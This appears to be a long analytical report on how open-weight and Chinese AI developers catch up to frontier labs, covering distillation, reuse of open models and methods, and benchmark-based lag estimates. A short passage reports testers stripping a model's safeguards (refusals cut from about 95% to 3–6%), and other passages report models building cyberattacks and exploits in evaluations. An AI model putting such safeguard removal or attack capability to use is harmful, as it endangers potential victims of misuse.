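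OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The Reuters report of November 2026 draws on different evidence: more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a 2025 paper, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents and used these to train a smaller model. The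 documents show that the practice is widespread, but they provide much less evidence of how much it improved the strongest Chinese models.

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the June accusation or the November findings, and Meituan and the university did not respond about the November findings. China's commerce ministry has rejected the American government's accusations, saying they have no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). The ministry also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a widely adopted technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

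Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for training competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

American officials give distillation the most weight. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on the campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities.

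Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, but he still expects a tenfold compute gap to matter.

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) attributes a large portion of open models' continuing catch-up to constant distillation from the strongest closed models. But six days later, responding to Anthropic's disclosure, Lambert would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. The two statements are compatible if distillation helps in many places without being essential in any of them. He also thinks its share is shrinking as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

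Lambert discussed the question again in September with JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, in the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). MiniMax's spending is also relevant, because the company used most of its research compute for work other than final training runs, however much it learned from other companies' models. That work includes making synthetic data, so not all of it is original research.

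SCSP warns that benchmark trends don't separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation. A direct test would train the same large model with and without a rival's outputs, but no company has published one.

Many of those who have taken a position have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the model in question and supports export controls on chips, and it says distillation undermines those controls. Lambert builds open models, and Millidge's employer, Zyphra, distils from other companies' models.

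Millidge expects little lasting harm to followers if they lose access to stronger models' outputs. In his view, American companies that buy worked solutions from human experts are distilling from people, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Chinese companies use models instead because they are much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts a temporary setback, with independent labs suffering more than large technology companies that have their own data. The investment firm Sequoia Capital considers distillation more important, arguing that it compresses the expensive last stage between a strong base model and a near-frontier system.

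A rough calculation shows how long the setback might last. Suppose distillation cuts the training compute a follower needs threefold, and catch-up progress from all sources is tenfold a year. Losing the teacher would then cost the follower

log 3 / log 10 ≈ 0.48 years,

or almost six months. If the saving were fivefold, the delay would be a little over eight months. With catch-up progress of only threefold a year, the same two savings would be worth twelve and almost eighteen months.

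This treats the loss as a single delay, after which the follower improves as fast as before. If followers need a steady supply of better teachers to keep up that pace, they would also progress more slowly afterwards, and the gap would keep growing. But they could still learn from open-weight models, which Lambert thinks may be easier to distil from than closed ones.

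## Open weights, public data and published methods

A follower can also save money by using what other developers publish. It can download an open-weight model instead of paying to pre-train one. A public dataset saves it the work of collecting and filtering text, and a published method can help it avoid experiments that would have failed. Leaders use the same material too. Followers who build on it depend on developers who may stop publishing.

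### Starting from another company's model

In March 2026, the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot that has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The company continued pre-training the model on mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions. The scores below all come from runs in Cursor's own test software.

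| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, from the work of Cursor's engineers | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, bug fixes in several languages | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks on a command line | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came within five points of GPT-5.4 on each test. Its largest gain over Kimi K2.5 was on CursorBench, the test closest to what Cursor trained it for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for K2.5 using Moonshot's own software, and Composer 2 would show almost no gain over that score.

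An industry blog, Digital Applied (2026), gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the pre-training of Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5. That run therefore took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about $7 million in chip rental at the speed and price used earlier for R1. This leaves out whatever training Moonshot added to produce K2.5. It also leaves out the research behind the run. If the run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at MiniMax or OpenAI, the whole programme cost roughly $30 million to $70 million.

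Cursor still had to do most of the training. It said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which uses the same base. Cursor may also have paid something for the base model. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used K2.5 through a hosting company under an authorised commercial partnership.

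Improving a base model is also much cheaper than producing its successor. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If K2's pre-training was 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, the new model would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost around $450 million at the same speed and rental price. According to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), the new model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters, and its pre-training used over 100,000 chips.

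Cursor obtained that much compute through SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. Its engineers had already gained practice in training a trillion-parameter model by working on Kimi, but Kimi's open weights didn't provide the chips needed to train the next model.

### Data that someone else has prepared

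Ai2 published the training data for Olmo 3 along with the model in November 2025. Its team used millions of chip-hours to produce the synthetic part of that data. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, a follower that downloads the data saves $2 million for every million chip-hours, as well as the staff time spent collecting and filtering the rest.

Better public data also makes the follower's own training run cheaper, as the small-scale experiment described earlier showed. But companies rarely publish the expert-written answers and simulated tasks they buy for post-training.

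Followers may still get some of that material cheaply by waiting. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, discussed signs that Chinese developers had begun to buy more outside data. Brand suggested that these developers might pay less than the leaders for the same data and training tasks because they buy later. He stressed that nobody outside the companies knows how much this matters.

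Lambert expects open models to stay close to closed ones in coding because of public code on GitHub and tasks that a computer can check. Cursor shows how to turn existing code into such tasks. An AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check the result. Any developer can do this with open-source projects that have good tests.

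### Learning from published failures

Cursor's reinforcement learning also drew on published methods. Many developers start from GRPO, a method DeepSeek published in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the second network that older methods often train to judge the answers.

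In its original form, GRPO gives answer i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is its score. Suppose seven of eight answers score 1 and the eighth fails completely, scoring 0. The failed answer has an advantage of −2.65. Now suppose that all eight are correct, but the eighth scores 0.99 because its code is slightly untidy. Its advantage is also −2.65, so training penalises a trivial flaw as heavily as a complete failure.

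A later paper on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified biases of this kind. Following that paper, Cursor removed a term that made training depend on answer length. Cursor also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the two advantages are −0.875 and −0.00875.

Published results do not always agree. Some researchers recommend ignoring answers that run past the length limit during training, while others found that this had mixed effects or caused unwanted growth in answer length. The papers helped Cursor decide what to test, but it still had to run its own small-scale test. It saw no benefit and left the method out.

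Nobody has measured how much a published recipe saves, but it could easily be worth more than a base model. In one year, Z.ai spent at least $189 million on research compute outside its final training runs. If other people's papers saved it a tenth of that, they were worth about $19 million, more than twice the estimated cost of pre-training K2.

Cursor has also published some lessons that were expensive to learn. When it trained with 4-bit numbers, a fast approximation in the arithmetic made reinforcement learning break down after roughly a hundred steps. Developers who read this can avoid the same failure.

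### Copying without a published method

Followers sometimes need to know only that something works. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A small academic team set out to match it knowing only the outline of its design. They released RoseTTAFold within seven months of DeepMind's model, on the same day DeepMind published the full method for AlphaFold 2.

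Epoch AI reads the two models' scores from a chart as 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones. It estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10^21. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes that the academics' V100 chips had a peak speed of about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, but the chips' specialised matrix units can run about four times as fast. If the team used those units equally efficiently, RoseTTAFold took about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2. The case is therefore better evidence that copying can be quick than that it saves compute.

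Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to train it, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. The comparison is therefore mostly between the pre-training of two base models, and is little help in estimating how much compute it takes to rediscover reasoning training.

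Anson Ho has also heard that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the model's announcement. This is hearsay, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its actual lead longer. A public demonstration makes it much easier for a rival to justify putting people and compute into the same idea. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed after the first had shown it was possible.

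Details also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to each other. Lambert says that people in Silicon Valley commonly discuss technical secrets with friends after work, while Chinese developers build more openly on each other's published work. He thinks open sharing helps good methods become standard faster. But even a follower that learns everything on the day of release has to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

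### What leaders take from open research

Leaders can read the same papers and use the same models as their followers. For example, multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method published by DeepSeek, helps developers of any size. A Transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it processes. MLA stores one much shorter list for each token and recalculates the keys and values from it.

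DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel, with 128 numbers per head. Ordinary attention of that size would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times fewer, which leaves more memory for long texts and for serving more users at once.

Cursor's base model came with MLA, so when Cursor divided long texts among several chips for training, the chips exchanged the short lists instead of the full keys and values. Cursor also used DeepEP, DeepSeek's open software for moving tokens between chips. For Composer 2.5, it switched its continued pre-training to Muon, the optimiser Moonshot had used for K2. SpaceX now owns Cursor, so it can use these methods with far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot has.

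OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so what they have adopted is harder to document. Meta reportedly used open models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI to help train a new model, according to TBS Graduates' *How China’s open-source AI is quietly reshaping global tech*. Epoch AI notes that large developers follow the academic literature, and it doubts that copying methods helps followers much more than leaders.

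Publishers also benefit from other people's research on their models. When Meta's Llama was the best open-weight family, researchers in the United States and China used it for their experiments, and Lambert says their findings influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen now has that role. Before training Composer 2, for example, Cursor tested its approach on a small Qwen model. It found that better prediction of code after continued pre-training led to better results from reinforcement learning, and it published this finding in a report that Alibaba can read.

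### Companies that run open models

Businesses can also use open-weight models without training anything. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In November, their Republican chairmen reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

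IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two American companies, Airbnb and DoorDash, use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures can leave out much of this use.

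The committees chose the companies as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how common such use is. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but many people download models they never use. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't go through OpenRouter, so its rankings understate the use of closed models.

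Spending data suggest that paid use of open-weight models is still fairly small. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. These figures would not include companies that run models on their own servers.

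Free weights can still be expensive to use. Brand says Kimi-K3 is so large that loading it takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Lambert thought other companies might need an extra month to adapt the model and run it at scale. As open models grow, fewer followers will be able to modify the best ones themselves.

Open weights also lower the cost of misuse, because a publisher cannot stop someone who has downloaded a model from removing its safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports on an assessment that found Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Testers reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. An attacker could therefore get this ability without paying for pre-training, distillation or research.

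### If the releases stop

A company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the publisher changes the terms for newer versions, though replacing that model may be harder. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model inside a larger system might take up to six months.

Cursor would have more to redo if it switched to another base model, because its training changed Kimi's own parameters. It could reuse its data, tasks and software but would have to repeat most of the training. If that training accounted for three quarters of Composer 2's compute, repeating it would cost around $20 million at the rate used above.

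A publisher's plans can change quickly, as Meta's did. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open-weight Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and early reports said its next generation of models would also be closed. By April 2026, Meta apparently planned to offer open versions "eventually", according to Epoch AI. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth.

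Followers had alternatives when Meta pulled back from open models. In September 2025, Qwen had already overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Baidu had also moved from closed to open models after R1's release.

Alibaba has changed direction too. Since mid-2024 it has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed, and in early 2026 it seemed to be moving further towards closed releases. In July, however, it announced that its next large Qwen model would be open-weight. Around the same time, Xi Jinping committed China to openness in AI in a speech.

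That commitment may not last. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Brand adds that MiniMax has made its licence more and more restrictive. Six Chinese models ranked above the best American one in the committees' comparison, so a single decision by Beijing could cut off several of the strongest publishers. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron models and a trillion-parameter model from the start-up Thinking Machines, which Lambert calls decent but short of the frontier.

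If all such releases stopped, followers could still train their own base models. With tenfold catch-up progress, matching K2 one year after its original $7 million run would cost about $700,000. But published methods help lower that cost, so it would fall more slowly if developers also stopped sharing research. A follower that wanted a base model on the scale of Cursor's next one would have to spend closer to $450 million.

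## Whether the follower lag has shrunk

When Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 in July 2026, many observers concluded that followers were catching up faster. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Interconnects claimed, more modestly, that the gap had narrowed to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

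Both compare one release with the months just before it. If the lag has been falling for years, a lead is worth less each year, and forecasters should assume the lag will keep falling. Measurements since 2023 conflict on whether the lag has been falling. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

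### Three eras, each with a faster catch-up

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They argue that a benchmark is informative only in the era it was made for, so they chose a separate set of benchmarks for each era. They then measured how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

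| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, to July 2024. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era and call the trend remarkably consistent. But three eras give only two halvings, and the second depends on measuring from the release of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and the time fell by less than a third when measured from GPT-5.2's release.

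The figure for reasoning models is also open to question. It matches the time from o1-preview, the first version of o1 OpenAI released, to an update of R1. The original R1 had already reached o1-preview's level on several benchmarks in January 2025, after 4.3 months. If that counts as catching up, the lag fell sharply after the first era and then rose slightly.

The lag can also shrink in months without the capability gap shrinking, if the leaders are improving faster. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can handle, doubled about every seven months up to 2025. scaling01 puts the recent doubling time for software tasks at about four months. At the old pace, the leader's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(8.5/7), or about 2.3, during a lag of 8.5 months. At the new pace, it grows by about the same factor in 4.8 months. The follower is therefore about as far behind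 in task length as before, even though the lag is only a little over half as long.

### A falling series and several flat ones

Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are another sign that the lag has shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks at the 23 open models that each beat every earlier open model, and measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June.

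That series applies one recent version of the index to every model. Its tests are hard, so older models bunch together near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of the 2023 models is noisy. The peak at DeepSeek-V3 may be unreliable for the same reason. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, V3 scored almost level with GPT-4o, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the first closed model to reach V3's score came out about three and a half months before V3.

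Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag have not fallen. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months. The increase is well within the uncertainty, and the methods differ, since the first estimate averages the lag over levels of capability and the second averages it over days.

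Both estimates favor followers because they count an open model as caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the leader's. If the open model must score higher than the leader, the 2026 average rises to six months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It then became much shorter but did not keep falling. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old.

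The mix of tasks explains some of the disagreement. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates the lag separately on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag barely changed, staying just under five months. In coding the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it rose moderately. An index that gives a lot of weight to programming and agents can therefore show followers catching up quickly even when they are not catching up in general.

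The date in Doubleword's title also allows a rough check. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, compared with 368 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2.

### The same models on three indexes

Raschka used the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the statistical approach the ECI also uses.

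The next table gives each model's lag at release, in months. The ECI figures for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 are calculated from Epoch AI's published scores and release dates. Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds results, so small differences mean little.

| Open-weight model | Intelligence Index | Progress Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | – | 2.3 | Level with the leader |
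| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 | – | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | – | 4.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | – | – | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | – | – | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Kimi-K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | – | 2.1 | – |

Only the Intelligence Index shows a large fall in the lag since 2024. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Llama 3.1-405B had been 71 days behind more than two years earlier. On the ECI, the lag grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026, but stayed above its 2024 level.

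Projections therefore depend on the index. scaling01 expects Chinese models to overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 if recent trends continue. By the same method, they never catch up on the ECI, because American models are improving faster on it. thezvi observes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi-K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so it did not change that projection.

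American open-weight models are further behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest of them, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind on the Progress Index. Moonshot achieved most of the short lags of recent months, and a typical developer of open models has not matched them.

### Public and private benchmarks

The Intelligence Index puts DeepSeek-V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas. Developers should not have been able to train on the questions in two of them, a hidden part of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and a programming test that CAISI built itself.

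A spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, finds the same pattern. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 usable measurements. By the time of the analysis, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

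Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, results on private tests better show how the models handle unfamiliar work. Similarly, Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it.

However, three problems with testing may make open models look further behind on private benchmarks than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' early scores. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold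 by luck.

In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag on both public and private benchmarks was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since then. Because the two groups have no benchmarks in common, this is strong evidence against a steady decline up to spring 2026. The analysis does not cover Kimi-K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came later.

### How release dates affect the lag

The lag drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows by one day each day until a better one replaces it. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It was then 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score on the Progress Index. The lag had grown to 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and to 93 days by 3 December, although neither model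 had changed.

A follower's lag is therefore shortest on the day it releases a model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of Kimi-K3. If Kimi-K3 was the best open model throughout that time, the lag rose from 95 to 195 days and averaged 145 days, or 4.8 months. Raschka's figure of three months for Kimi-K3 and Epoch AI's average of four to six months could thus describe much the same situation.

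The daily average lag matters more to someone who wants to use the best open model on an ordinary day. It can fall even if the release-day lag stays the same, if followers release models more often. For example, if each new open model is three months behind when it appears, the daily average is six months when releases come every six months and four months when they come every two.

### Stronger models that leaders keep private

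All these figures compare publicly available models. Leaders often have better models that they are still testing or have decided not to sell, so the lag between developers' best models is probably longer than the lag between their public ones.

Cloutier and colleagues consider whether followers appear to be catching up only because leaders now spend longer on safety testing before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5, a closely related model. In these two cases the delay became shorter, so it cannot explain a fall in the public lag. But two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the mid-February date is a guess.

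In July, scaling01 argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their next models, and that talk of catching up would end once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached roughly the same level on the Progress Index within nine weeks. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55, two points above both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot did not lose ground as the argument implied it would, though the leaders may by then have had even better unreleased models.

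### The shrinkage that survives

Chinese developers are much closer to the public American frontier than they were in May 2024, when they trailed by 14 months. The best open-weight models also caught up faster in 2026 than in late 2025. On the ECI, the lag at release fell from 7.5 months for DeepSeek-V3.2 to about five for Kimi-K3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag on the Progress Index suggests that it kept falling. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also reports a shorter lag in tests of cyberattack skills, at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

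The evidence does not show that the lag halves with each era. Open models came within two to four months of the leaders in 2024 and early 2025 and then fell further behind, so the narrowing in 2026 could also be temporary. There is also no good evidence that the lag on private tests has shrunk over the long term. Extending the fall from 2025 to 2026 in a straight line would predict that followers soon overtake the leaders, but that forecast would be based on two releases from one company.

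The next strong open-weight model will help to show whether the lag has shrunk. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. An open model that reaches its score by mid-January 2027 will match Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days. If none does so before April, the lag will be back to about five months.

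## Capabilities that followers do not match cheaply

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, but the lag varies widely by ability. It has been as short as one or two months in coding and is seven or more in some other areas. A follower that quickly matches a leader's score may also need a much larger or slower model to do so.

### Abilities with longer lags

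In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months in general capability. That lag corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared short cyber tasks with long ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. The long test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which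 is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The lag may have shortened since. AISI later found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Moonshot published the Kimi weights about five months after Fable 5 came out.

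A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. In a separate study, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Epoch AI also tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the leaders improved steadily, a model seven months behind would score about 44%. The test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so the estimate is rough.

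Older results suggest even longer lags. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models*, Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes in METR's last test of a Chinese model. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older.

### Two versions of one index

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both the new version and the previous one, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46. The gap between them grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

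The gap grew again when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, by the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), gives scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi, which had fallen to twelfth place. Artificial Analysis' own listing, *Kimi*, gives 46 on a slightly earlier version. Half of the 18-point gap comes from the change of tests, and a third from later changes, mainly the new Claude model.

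Version 5 of the index added two tests. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether models can change real open-source programs in ways a maintainer would accept. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a command line. The revision also updated the tests of factual recall, research physics and difficult academic questions, and dropped three others, including one on long documents. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 40% in the September version and 20% before that, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

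The July model's scores in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* show how much harder some of the newer tests are. One of these tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, was already in the index before version 5.

| Kind of work | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 85.0% | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 12.6% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: 93.5% | Terminal-Bench-Science: 8.1% |
| Academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam: 46.9% | HLE-Diamond: 26.9% |
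| Research physics | CritPt: 23.4% | CritPt v2, hard subset: 40.5% |

Physics is the exception, perhaps because the new version lets models run code.

Harder tests can widen the gap in scores between two models even if the difference in capability stays the same. Suppose the leader's capability is 3 and the follower's is 2 in the Rosetta Stone equation, with a slope of 1. They score 95% and 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, but 62% and 38% on one of difficulty 2.5. An 18-point gap therefore can't be converted directly into months. The Progress Index, which is meant to adjust for difficulty, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind in early December.

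The gap also depends on the type of task. AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, makes up 15% of the index. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1781 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1672. The index converts a rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so this difference is worth

0.15 × 100 × (1781 − 1672)/2000 ≈ 0.8 points.

Almost all of the 18 points must therefore come from the other tests. Raschka (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a weaker model, Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work but 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

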